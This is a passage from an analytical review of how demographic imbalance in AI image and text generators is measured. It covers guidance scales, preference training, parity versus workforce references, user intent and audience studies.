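If a model raises each group's share to the power *k* and rescales the results to sum to 100%, a *k* above 1 exaggerates the existing imbalance. With two groups, a *k* of 2 turns a 60% share into 69%, and a *k* of 5 turns it into 88%. In this case logit(*q*) = *k* × logit(*p*), where *p* is a group's original share and *q* is its new one, so *k* is the slope of the exaggeration. The temperature setting in language models does the same to the probabilities of the next word, with *k* equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

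*Generating the Modal Worker* reports an example of this pattern in its worker profiles, where all four language models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by roughly 48 percentage points. The real share can therefore be at most about 52%, so the models turned a nearly even split into profiles in which almost all housekeepers were Hispanic.

Temperature probably did not cause this. The researchers left it at the default, which normally preserves some randomness in word choice, so the models must have given one answer nearly all the probability. The order of the fields may have contributed to the lack of variety in gender. The name was the first of the seven fields, and a model that keeps generating the same few first names has in effect chosen the gender before it reaches the gender field.

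A model that repeats its most likely answer exaggerates the workforce's skew only if that answer matches the workforce's majority group. Otherwise it reverses the skew, as with the chefs in the same profiles, who are mostly female.

### Guidance in image generators

Most of the image generators in these audits are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅. Classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

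ε<sub>guided</sub> = ε(∅) + *w* [ε(*c*) − ε(∅)].

The number *w* is the guidance scale. When *w* is 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference between that prediction and the one for the empty prompt, so the images fit the prompt better but vary less. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), for instance, raising the scale from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered general measures of variety for Stable Diffusion 1.4, though the test did not concern demographic groups.

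An idealised version of guidance shows how it could change the shares of men and women. It draws an image *x* with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) *p*(*c*|*x*)<sup>*w*</sup>. If the prompt fits all images of men equally well, and likewise all images of women, the odds of a man become

*O*<sub>guided</sub> = *O*<sub>∅</sub> × (*O*<sub>c</sub> / *O*<sub>∅</sub>)<sup>*w*</sup>,

where *O*<sub>∅</sub> stands for the odds with the empty prompt and *O*<sub>c</sub> for the odds with the actual prompt at a scale of 1. Suppose the empty prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, and "a doctor" produces 60% men. At a scale of 7.5, which Gupta and Brown used, the share of men rises to 95%.

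If the empty prompt instead produces 70% men, the same calculation gives only 8% men for "a doctor". The prompt makes men less likely than they are by default, and guidance magnifies that difference until men become the minority. Real generators follow the idealised formula only loosely, so the exact figures are not reliable predictions, but the example shows that guidance need not favour the group already in the majority.

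In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on generators including Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and the recent FLUX.2. They split a model's distance from a target into the part already present at a reference guidance scale and the part that appears when the scale changes. In unmodified models, raising the scale generally increased the majority group's share. The effect was smaller when the prompt and the empty prompt had similar skews, as the formula predicts. Models that other researchers had corrected at one scale also moved away from their target at other scales. Because only the guidance changed, this is much stronger evidence of causation than a comparison between different models.

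Roos and colleagues found that the same trained model can weaken or strengthen an imbalance in its training data, depending on the settings used to generate images. They trained a generator on faces in which at least 95% of the young people were women and at least 95% of the old people were men. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the link between age and gender was weaker in the output than in the training data, and with strong guidance it was stronger. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, men made up between 94.9% and 98.7% of the generated lawyers, depending on the number of steps. Roos and colleagues suspect that taking few steps introduces numerical errors that happen to lead the model to rarer images.

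An audit at one setting therefore doesn't describe the model at every setting users may choose. Rahman and colleagues propose testing a range of guidance scales and reporting the largest distance from the reference. They treat the reference as a separate choice the auditor makes in advance.

Guidance cannot be the whole explanation. Girrbach and colleagues ran Flux-Schnell with guidance switched off, yet it enlarged the majority gender's share in more occupations than any other model they tested. Flux-Schnell's developers trained it to reproduce a larger model's results in a few steps, so it may have inherited the effects of guidance from that model.

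### Preference training and prompt rewriting

Preference training changes a model so that it produces answers people rate highly. In the usual mathematical description, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the answer's predicted rating and a smaller β lets ratings change the model more. Suppose stories with a female protagonist are rated *d* higher, whatever the occupation. The odds that the protagonist is a woman then rise by a factor of exp(*d*/β) in every occupation, which is a uniform shift. If *d* is 2β, an occupation whose protagonists were 33% women ends up with 78%. A small β also concentrates nearly all the probability on the best-rated answers, so variety falls even if the ratings differ only slightly.

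This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion about the surplus of women in their stories. *Generating the Modal Worker* offers a related explanation for Gemini's mostly female engineers and software developers, citing reports that Google tuned the model for diversity. Both explanations remain guesses until someone compares a model before and after tuning, which would be straightforward for an open model whose developer has released both versions.

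Prompt rewriting can reduce a skew without changing the model. Suppose a service adds "male" or "female" with equal probability to half of the prompts that don't mention gender. If the generator follows the added word, the share of women rises from 10% to 30% among engineers and falls from 90% to 70% among nurses. Both occupations move towards an even split. A service that added "female" more often than "male" would instead shift every occupation towards women, unless its share of women was already very high.

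Image generators tend to follow words that specify gender. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with training captions that named a gender, 98.4% of the images matched the gender in the original photograph. Contreras suggests that Amazon's Nova Canvas was less skewed than the workforce most likely because Amazon rewrites prompts or filters images, but had no direct evidence of how the system works. More balanced training data could have the same effect.

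### The evidence for images and text

It is well established that image models exaggerate the male majority in mostly male occupations, relative to the US workforce. Girrbach and colleagues found this in about four fifths or more of these occupations with every model they tested, and Contreras's results for commercial models agree. Nova Canvas shows that the exaggeration is avoidable. In mostly female occupations, the outcome depends on the model, and some of the largest published gaps are reversals, in which the model shows mostly men. The evidence that image models add to the skew of their training data is weaker. It comes mainly from old versions of Stable Diffusion, where matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent effect, and from experiments in which guidance added its own skew.

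For text, the worker profiles often exaggerate gender imbalances, because a model that keeps the workforce's majority gender tends to assign that gender to nearly every profile. Results for race are mixed. Across the four models combined, the shares of White, Hispanic and Asian workers varied more between occupations than they do in the workforce, but the share of Black workers did not. The stories mainly show a shift towards women rather than exaggeration.

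These findings about text all use the workforce as the baseline. None of the story or profile audits measured the training data, so they cannot show whether the language models added to its skew.

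## What is the case for equal shares as the reference?

Some benchmarks treat any departure from equal shares as bias, often with little argument. They don't compare the model with the workforce or with its training data. Several of the arguments for parity are reasons not to use labour statistics as the reference, but they don't show that the right figure is 50%.

### How parity became a default

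An early example is *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), which tested three image generators on 83 professions. For each profession, the generators made nine images from a prompt such as "a person who works as a nurse". The researchers measured the average distance from equal shares across *k* categories:

MAD = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>a</sub> |*q*(*a*) − 1/*k*|.

Gender had two categories and skin tone had ten. A score of 0, which requires equal shares, appears in the results as "unbiased".

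| | Gender | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 0 |
| minDALL-E | 0.198 | 0.169 |
| Karlo | 0.355 | 0.171 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.362 | 0.170 |
| One category only | 0.500 | 0.180 |

The gender scores are hard to interpret because nine images is a small sample. The published figures imply that the researchers calculated a score for each profession and then averaged the scores. In that case, a generator that drew women and men with equal probability would still score about 0.14, so minDALL-E was closer to parity than its 0.198 suggests.

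It is unclear why equal shares should be the standard for skin tone. The ten tones are steps on a scale, and nothing about the scale implies that a tenth of people belong at each step. Photographs of a real population spread evenly over four of the tones would score 0.12, two thirds of the maximum.

Language benchmarks adopted parity in the same year. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large set of tests known as HELM, counts the words for each group in the text that a model generates. If male words such as "his" occur five times and female words twice, the score is

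½ (|2/7 − ½| + |5/7 − ½|) = 0.214.

The count can include words about real people. A model that summarises an article about Winston Churchill has to write "he", which may move its score away from 0.

HELM's developers use equal shares by default but allow other references. They distinguish this word-count score from fairness, which they define through differences in accuracy between groups. Later surveys blurred the distinction. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the score as HELM's way of evaluating fairness, and *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a fairness definition. HELM's developers had not shown that unequal counts are unfair, and that conclusion does not follow from the formula.

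*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) states its assumption that equal shares are desired. For each image, a virtual coin flip decides whether the method steers Stable Diffusion towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. Jung and colleagues later tested this method on the ENIAC programmers. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues count a share between 46% and 54% as fair, which supplies the acceptance rule that Smith and colleagues found missing from most of this literature.

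They present the assumption as a consequence of statistical parity, the criterion of equal acceptance rates from the hiring example. But equal rates produce equal shares only if as many women as men apply. For images, the criterion requires that gender be independent of occupation, so a model that showed 40% women in every occupation would also satisfy it.

The argument in *DALL-Eval* also leaves open what the mix of people should be. Cho and colleagues write that the professions "should not be related to a specific gender or skin tone", which is a reason only to show the same mix in every profession.

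Luo, Huang and colleagues (*BiasIG*, 2026) also hold that identity should be statistically independent of occupation, but they measure generated workers against US labour statistics, in which gender and occupation are strongly related. A model that matched these statistics perfectly would therefore violate their principle. They describe the statistics as practical proxies rather than universal targets, which makes the conflict less serious but does not remove it.

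Equal shares remain a common reference in newer work. *CLEVA* (2023) adopted HELM's score for Chinese-language models, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package, implements the count behind that score and gives equal shares as its example of a reference. The fairness score that Contreras used in 2025 and the "perfectly fair" model that Jaiswal and colleagues described in 2026 also assume equal shares. Other researchers decline to choose a reference. *FairGen* (2025), for example, presents a method for producing any desired distribution and treats which one is fair as outside its scope.

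Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, reviewed the references used in studies of generated images and found that researchers rarely justify them explicitly. This criticism applies to studies that use labour statistics as much as to those that use parity.

### Invented people and past barriers

An invented chief executive has no true gender for a model to get wrong, so the fact that women are not half of US chief executives does not make parity inaccurate. This weakens the case for the workforce reference, but it does not establish parity, because a model that made 40% or 70% of its invented chief executives women would be no more mistaken about them than one that made 50% women.

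A prompt that gives no reason to prefer one group also doesn't support equal shares over population shares. One can respond by weighting every group equally, which produces equal shares, or by weighting every resident equally, which produces each group's share of the resident population.

A second argument for equal shares is that a model that copies workforce statistics will reproduce the results of past exclusion in its images. Zheng and colleagues note that the share of women in an occupation is the result of education, hiring, promotion and discrimination, among other things. The statistic combines all of these, so it cannot show which differences are just.

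This is a good reason not to adopt labour statistics as a target without further argument. But it supports parity only if the shares would have been equal without the barriers. That is at least possible for gender, since women are about half of the population, though people disagree about how far the remaining differences reflect preferences.

Equal shares by race could not occur across the US workforce even if every barrier disappeared. Non-Hispanic American Indians and Alaska Natives are 0.68% of US residents, too few to fill the 12.5% of every occupation that equal shares for the eight census categories would require. If the aim is to show a workforce without barriers, the resident population is a better first approximation than equal shares, although it ignores differences between groups in age and in where people live.

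### What images do to viewers

Another argument for parity is based on how images affect the people who see them. If pictures influence what viewers think is normal or possible, a generator that nearly always shows engineers as men might discourage women from becoming engineers. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly with image search.

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked people in the United States to estimate how many women and men work in various occupations. The estimates were already fairly accurate, with an *R*² of 0.72 against the actual shares. Showing participants search results with a manipulated proportion of women changed their estimates by about 7% on average.

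The 7% is easy to misread as 7 percentage points. It means that the search results determined about 7% of a participant's later opinion. If the other 93% came from the participant's earlier estimate, then

new estimate = 0.93 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × share shown.

Suppose a viewer correctly believes that women are 20% of the workers in an occupation. Search results with 20% women would leave the estimate unchanged, while results with 50% would raise it to 22.1% and results with 80% to 24.2%.

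In this example, the two most obvious aims are to give viewers accurate beliefs, which requires results that match the workforce, and to produce the largest possible increase, which requires showing as many women as possible. Parity is not the best choice for either. It would suit someone who wanted viewers to believe, after years of exposure, that every occupation is evenly split, though that belief would be wrong for most occupations.

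Kay and colleagues take no position on whether designers should change their systems. When the University of Washington (2015) announced the results, Munson said he hoped designers would at least make a conscious choice, and he expected them to reach different conclusions.

Images may also affect decisions. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, ran Google image searches in the main languages of 52 countries. In countries with greater gender inequality, the first 100 results contained more men than women. They then showed US participants images for unfamiliar job titles. Participants who saw a more equal mix of men and women were more likely to choose a woman as a job candidate.

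Unfamiliar jobs make a sensitive test because participants know little about them. The effect may be smaller for jobs such as nurse or engineer, about which people already have firm beliefs. The comparison is also between more and less inequality, so it supports reducing a large skew, but a set with 40% women might work as well as one with 50%.

Two experiments by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024 and 2025, also found that online images affect viewers. In the first, people who searched Google for images of occupations had more gender-biased beliefs afterward than people who searched for written descriptions. This shows that images can have a stronger effect than text, but it doesn't show which mix of images would be best.

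The second experiment was about age. Online images tend to show women as younger than men in the same occupations, although US census data show no such difference. Looking at these images strengthened the same bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. Equal shares of women and men would not correct this, because a set of 50 young women and 50 older men could still lead viewers to think the men are more experienced.

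The most direct evidence about generated images comes from a preregistered experiment by Nouar AlDahoul and colleagues, published in 2025. Viewing an inclusive set of AI-generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and viewing a non-inclusive set increased them. Labelling the images as AI-generated made no difference. This is evidence that a developer can do some good by making a skewed generator more varied. But because the experiment compared inclusive sets with non-inclusive ones, it cannot show that equal shares work better than, for example, the shares of the resident population.

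An experiment could test the case for parity specifically by showing different groups of participants 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% or 80% women, then measuring the outcome that matters, such as whether girls consider engineering. The effect might level off once girls have seen a few women engineers, or it might keep growing beyond 50%. In either case, 50% would have no special importance. Parity might still be a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how the effect changes with the share of women, since it avoids a strong skew in either direction.

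### When there are no statistics

Official statistics don't cover every attribute and role, and Richter and colleagues suggest that this is why equal shares are popular in studies of topics other than occupations. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses population statistics for some attributes and equal shares for those it describes as lacking reliable figures, such as ability, age and body type.

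Age is an odd example, because censuses record it. In other cases, an auditor may lack statistics on the people in a role but have them for the people who could fill it. For example, there are no statistics on the world's most beautiful people, but an auditor could compare the people on the magazine covers generated by Jaiswal's models with a country's resident population.

For an attribute such as body type, equal shares may be the only reference available. Researchers can use it to calculate a result, but the lack of an alternative is not a reason to treat that result as a measure of fairness.

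### How the list of categories changes parity

Parity requires equal shares for every category, so someone has to decide what the categories are. With four racial groups, each gets 25%. If an auditor splits one of them in two, there are five groups with 20% each, and the people in the split group now get 40% in total. Neither the population nor the images have changed, but a model that matched the reference before the split no longer does. In general, splitting one of *k* categories into *m* parts raises its total share from 1/*k* to

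*m* / (*k* − 1 + *m*).

Splitting one of the four groups into three parts would give it half of the total.

Auditors face this choice in practice. Luo and colleagues divide race into White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. If they had used equal shares as their reference, East and South Asian people together would have received 50%, while a single Asian category would have received a third. They leave out Hispanic people because that category includes people of many different appearances, so equal shares would set no share for Hispanic people. Both decisions make sense for labelling images, but neither justifies changing how often a group should appear.

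Gender has the same problem when an auditor adds a third category for non-binary people. Equal shares then give each category 33.3%, so a model that shows 50% women is judged to show too many. Many auditors avoid this by using only two categories, which sets the reference for women at 50% but gives non-binary people no share.

Population shares don't change in this way. If an auditor splits a group that makes up 20% of residents, the parts still add up to 20%. The population reference does depend on categories in other ways, as the treatment of Hispanic workers in US labour statistics shows.

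One reply is that auditors should choose their categories before they see any results, for example from the national census, so that they can't adjust the list to get the verdict they want. But two countries with similar populations may use different census categories, and parity would then require different images for each. A better defence is that some categories matter beyond their administrative use. One could argue that women and men, as the two largest gender groups, have equal standing and so deserve equal visibility. That argument has to be made separately for each attribute, and it is harder to make for ten skin tones.

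### Small groups

Parity also gives more weight to each member of a small group. With equal shares for the eight US census categories, each American Indian or Alaska Native person would count 85 times as much as each non-Hispanic white person. Zheng and colleagues add that a group can appear underrepresented under parity merely because it is small, even if each of its members has the same weight as everyone else.

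A defender of parity may welcome this result, because at a share of 0.68%, a user who generates 100 images has about an even chance of never seeing an American Indian or Alaska Native person. The model would match the population, but most users would rarely see the group. If the purpose is to make viewers aware that a group exists, its share of the population is a poor guide to how often it should appear.

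That purpose doesn't require equal shares, however, because a minimum share would also make small groups visible. For example, each of the eight categories could get 5% of the images, with the remaining 60% distributed in proportion to population. American Indians and Alaska Natives would then have 5.4% of the images and non-Hispanic white people 39.7%. Each member of the smaller group would still count about 12 times as much as each member of the larger one, compared with 85 times under equal shares.

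A minimum share needs its own justification. Zheng and colleagues observe that it becomes a distribution only once someone specifies which groups it covers, how high it is and how to divide the rest. It also depends on the list of categories, since a group would receive the guarantee twice if an auditor split it in two. Its advantage over parity is that its supporters have to state how much visibility they want.

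### Balanced images and real inequality

If images influence beliefs, balanced images could also mislead. Someone who often sees images of women running companies may conclude that women run half of all companies, and may then see less need to ask why the actual share is 33.0%. This objection relies on the same evidence as the argument from influence, so a supporter of parity cannot easily accept one and dismiss the other.

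According to the formula based on Kay's study, a viewer who correctly estimates that 33% of chief executives are women would raise that estimate to about 34.2% after seeing a balanced set. That error is small, though repeated exposure might increase it. The change in estimates doesn't show whether the error would weaken support for measures against discrimination, and seeing more women in charge might also make viewers less willing to accept their absence.

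How strong the objection is depends on what the image is for. In an article about the lack of women in engineering, a picture of an evenly mixed team of engineers undermines the point. A children's book makes no claim about the labour market, and few parents would want its characters to match the demographics of the workforce. A user who types only "an engineer" doesn't say what the picture is for, and it may end up in either place.

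Parity and accuracy conflict less when a model starts far from both. Most of the image generators in published audits showed a smaller share of women than the workforce has, so moving them towards parity would often have made them more accurate too, at least until they passed the real share. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, applying Fair Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised its score against population and labour statistics from 86.6 to 89.2, where higher is better.

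### Deliberate overrepresentation

Friedrich and colleagues consider going beyond equal shares. They suggest that temporarily overrepresenting a group, for example in advertisements, could draw attention to discrimination against it. They also mention a more cautious approach, reducing existing imbalances gradually so that viewers get used to new proportions. They don't recommend a particular share, and their software lets the user set any ratio.

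The case for overrepresentation is similar to the case for affirmative action. If decades of pictures have shown engineers as men, a balanced set today does little to offset them. In the example based on Kay's study, a set with 80% women moved the viewer's estimate twice as far as a balanced set. So anyone who supports equal shares only because they influence viewers has to explain why they would stop at 50%.

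As it stands, the proposal gives an auditor no distribution to measure against, because "more than now" doesn't specify proportions. In their experiment, Richter and colleagues had to group together all responses that favoured showing the majority gender less than half the time, which made up 12% of the total. For chief executives, that group includes everything from four men in ten to none.

Zheng and colleagues list what a corrective target must state: its objective, the groups it covers, the direction and size of the adjustment, the basis for that size, and how to divide the remaining share. For two genders, one simple rule would be

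*t* = ½ + λ(½ − *p*),

where *p* is women's share of the workforce, *t* is their target share of the images and λ is the strength of the correction. When λ is 0, the target is parity. When λ is 1, it reverses the workforce's shares.

With λ at ½, the target for engineers, 16% of whom are women, would be 67% women. If women reached 40% of engineers, the target would fall to 55%, and at 50% it would equal parity and the correction would end. This gives "temporarily" a definite meaning, but nothing in the formula shows that ½ is the right strength. Justifying it would require evidence that it produces the intended change in viewers better than a weaker or stronger correction does.

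Women are 87% of nurses in Gupta and Brown's statistics, so the same rule would set a target of about 69% men for nursing. Someone who wants to break the link between gender and occupation should accept that target, but someone who wants to compensate for discrimination against women may not. Compensation would require a rule that applies only to occupations from which women were excluded.

With more than two groups, the rule must also specify which groups' shares fall. Suppose a developer doubles the share of Black people among generated doctors. The additional images could replace images of white doctors only, or of doctors from every other group in proportion. The second option would also reduce the share of Hispanic doctors, which may defeat the purpose.

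The language models that made 77% to 100% of their US chief executives women do not appear to follow a policy of this kind. They also made most of their nurses women, whereas the rule for breaking the link between gender and occupation would require mostly men. Their output looks more like a uniform shift towards women than a correction aimed at particular occupations. An auditor could still call the chief executives a success after seeing the results, but any share above 33.0% would have passed that test. The judgement is meaningful only if the auditor chooses the target before seeing the results.

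## Can output be measured against what the user wanted?

User intent gives a clear standard for only some prompts. A request for "a woman firefighter" specifies the gender, so an image of a man is wrong. A request for the US Founding Fathers specifies neither gender nor race, but both are known from the historical record. For a request for "a boss", neither the wording nor the context makes one gender or race the right answer.

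An auditor who uses intent as the reference has to judge each attribute separately, because a single prompt can state one attribute, imply another and leave others open. For example, "A woman selling fruit at a market in Lagos" states the gender, makes it very likely that the user expects a Black woman, and leaves her age open.

### When the prompt states the attribute

Hutchinson and colleagues hold that an image should show whatever the prompt specifies. If a user asks for eight tall buildings, a viewer should be able to count eight. When a prompt requests a demographic group, the reference distribution is therefore 100% that group, so evaluators don't have to choose between parity and labour statistics. If the group's share of the output is *q*, the total variation distance is 1 − *q*, the fraction of images that don't show that group.

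Image generators usually draw the gender that the prompt requests. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images of people at work from the same random starting point, changing only the word "man" or "woman" in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew the requested gender in 97.4% of images, and three other generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, drew it in every image.

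An image can show the requested gender and still not be what the user wanted. In these pairs, the men tended to do the job while the women tended to pose for the camera, so someone who asked for a woman engineer for a recruitment poster might get a woman posing instead of working. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced this difference by having the generator follow the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman" during the first steps, which largely fix the layout, and then follow the user's prompt. This removed 79% to 97% of the gap in features such as pose, gaze and activity, and at least 95% of the images still showed the requested gender.

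Generators follow requests for skin colour less reliably. Nizam and Davis tested EntiGen, an earlier method that adds descriptions of particular groups to prompts, against a target of one third each for light, medium and dark skin. Dark skin made up 78% of the images for high-status occupations and 93% for low-status ones. They suggest that captions seldom mention light skin where it is the norm, so models respond strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin". If so, a user who asks for a light-skinned person in a job the model usually depicts with dark-skinned people may not get one.

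### When the context implies it

Companies and researchers sometimes add instructions to prompts to make the people in generated images more diverse. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how such instructions affect pictures of historical events. Its benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each pairs an event with a role in it and lists the groups that took part. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them with the help of Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

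The researchers prompted DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative participants. They repeated each prompt with two added instructions, one to show people "from diverse gender / racial groups" and one suggesting that anyone could hold the role irrespective of gender or race. They then used the classifier FairFace to label the faces.

One accuracy measure is the fraction of possible groups that an image correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose everyone at an event was White, but the image shows White, Black and East Asian faces. The image is wrong about two of FairFace's seven racial categories, so it scores 5/7, or 71%.

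| Model and attribute | No instruction | "Diverse groups" | "Anyone can hold the role" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, race | 64.9% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, race | 63.7% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| DALL·E 3, gender | 78.4% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, gender | 71.8% | 71.7% | 70.7% |

The instructions reduced DALL·E 3's accuracy for race by more than 8 points. The gender results for the "diverse groups" instruction are less certain, because all four scores that Wan and colleagues published for it are the same for both models, which suggests a copying error.

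DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without any instruction. Its images showed on average 1.3 more racial groups than had taken part in the event, and the instructions raised this to 2.0 and 2.2. Labelling errors probably explain some of the extra groups. If a classifier mislabels 5% of faces, an image with ten faces has a 40% chance of at least one wrong label, and each wrong label can add a group that was absent from the image. Since the classifier makes such errors with or without the instructions, the drop in accuracy when they are added is better evidence than the accuracy level itself.

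Wan and colleagues report that divergence from the real level of diversity rose by 182% on average. The rises were 50% and 63% for race and more than 300% for gender, where DALL·E 3 started only 5 points from the historical record. For race, images became more diverse in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in about two thirds of those cases.

The researchers reversed the drop in scores by having a language model look up who took part and add the answer to the prompt. DALL·E 3 scored 68.6% and 69.5% for race when given both the diversity instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia, which was higher than with no instruction. The test favours this method, because the researchers had searched Wikipedia in the same way to create the answer key. Even so, the result suggests that a system can promote diversity where the context allows it and follow the factual record elsewhere.

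Historical facts are a guide to what users want only if they want a historically accurate picture. A theatre designer planning a production with a mixed cast may ask for diverse Founding Fathers. Wan's measure would count the result as an error, even though the designer requested it. If a company adds the same instruction without telling the user, the user's request does not justify the result.

A place name usually narrows down the demographics a user wants less than a historical event does. "An office worker in Tokyo" makes a Japanese person likely, but foreigners work there too, and the prompt implies nothing about gender. Showing only Europeans would clearly not match the user's intent, whereas one foreigner in 20 images could be reasonable. That intent rules out some extreme distributions but doesn't determine which of the rest is right. Place can also affect what a stated attribute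 means. Hutchinson and colleagues note that "tall" and "dark-skinned" have different points of reference in Japan and South Africa.

### Recognising when groups differ

To respond to context, a model has to recognise when group membership matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues call this ability difference awareness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups the same.

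Their own benchmark contains 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets are about facts, including law. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, although employers generally may not select by religion. The other four depend on value judgements, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The correct answer distinguishes between the groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest.

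Wang and colleagues use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction,

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions).

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly distinguishes between them in 200 of the 1,000 where it should not. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score a third on both.

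The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither gender was. When prompts encouraged distinctions, the models also made them where they shouldn't. These models are now old, but the results suggest that developers shouldn't use one general instruction for every prompt.

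Wang and colleagues left out sentence completions such as "The woman worked as" because the prompts don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A request for "a boss" doesn't specify this either.

In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can be accurate about groups without prejudging individuals. They were responding to Google's Gemini, which had produced unrequested images of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis. They used 19 US statistics, on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy, to write factual questions about which group has the highest or lowest rate. They also wrote scenarios in which a model has to choose between individuals. In one, a security guard considers which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting. The researchers wanted models to choose members of each group equally often over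 many repetitions.

The language models could both answer factual questions and respond fairly to the scenarios, at least for gender. GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about gender correctly and 55% of those about race, and its fairness scores in the scenarios were 98% for gender and 96% for race. Four image generators did little better than chance on the facts, scoring 49% to 58% for gender and 23% to 30% for race. But their factual prompts asked for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest or lowest rate, and it is unclear what such a portrait should show.

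Drawing only the group with the highest rate of a trait may also misrepresent the people who have it. Suppose a group is 10% of the population and 30% of its members are poor, compared with 10% of everyone else. It has the highest poverty rate but makes up only 25% of poor people. A generator that always drew a member of this group for "a poor person" would pass the factual test but leave out the other 75%.

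Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits variety. If a model answers questions with *k* options correctly a fraction *a* of the time, its normalised entropy cannot exceed

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*.

With two options and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.47. This trade-off applies to repeated answers to the same factual question, so a model can still correctly answer that most chief executives are men and vary the gender of the executives it invents.

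Their fairness score doesn't require equal shares either. It combines entropy with a measure of whether the model responds similarly to questions about the highest and the lowest rate, so a generator that drew a man every time would get a perfect score.

### When nothing settles it

Hutchinson and colleagues consider two ways to handle a prompt such as "a boss". One is to make the image as vague as the text, for example by drawing a stick figure or showing someone from behind. This is the most literal way to match the request, since the picture specifies nothing the prompt left open, but it is useless to someone who needs a realistic portrait. The other is to return a set of images that covers the possible interpretations. They consider this more practical but leave open how to measure variety and which possibilities to include.

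A requirement to cover the possibilities does not determine each group's share. Ten pictures of bosses cover both women and men whether they include five women or two. Choosing between these sets requires another rule, such as parity, the workforce reference or the average preference of users.

Asking for diversity in the prompt does not specify which distribution the user wants. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five image generators on five occupations, with ten images from a neutral prompt and ten from a prompt that explicitly asked for diversity. With the diversity prompt, the share of women in Grok-2's images rose from 0% to 100% for both chief executives and software engineers. In Imagen 4.0's images, it rose from 0% to 90% for software engineers but fell from 100% to 40% for nurses. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo showed only White nurses with the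 neutral prompt and only Black nurses with the diversity prompt.

With ten images, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 31 points, but chance can't explain a change from 0% to 100%. The models may have overshot because they generated each picture separately, with no record of the other nine. If a model responds to the instruction by avoiding the usual group, it will do so every time.

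### What users consider appropriate

Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity, which gender balance they considered appropriate in AI-generated images. Participants first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Six were about the share of men or women among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners (apparently meaning kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. The other nine were included to hide the study's purpose.

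Each participant then saw 11 images for one of the six categories, chosen at random. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from none to ten. About 120 people judged each category, and half of them saw the images in reverse order. The table compares the balance participants chose with the one they believed to be real.

| Category | Believed share of men | Same as belief | Smaller majority | Equal shares | Reversed majority | Larger majority |
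|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80% | 18% | 43% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 29% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Kindergartner | 21% | 30% | 21% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

The last five columns omit the roughly 6% of participants who thought the category was evenly split or misjudged which gender was in the majority. Overall, 26% of responses matched the participant's belief exactly, 5% chose parity and 12% reversed the majority. Another 14% wanted only the typical gender, although these participants believed the category also included the other.

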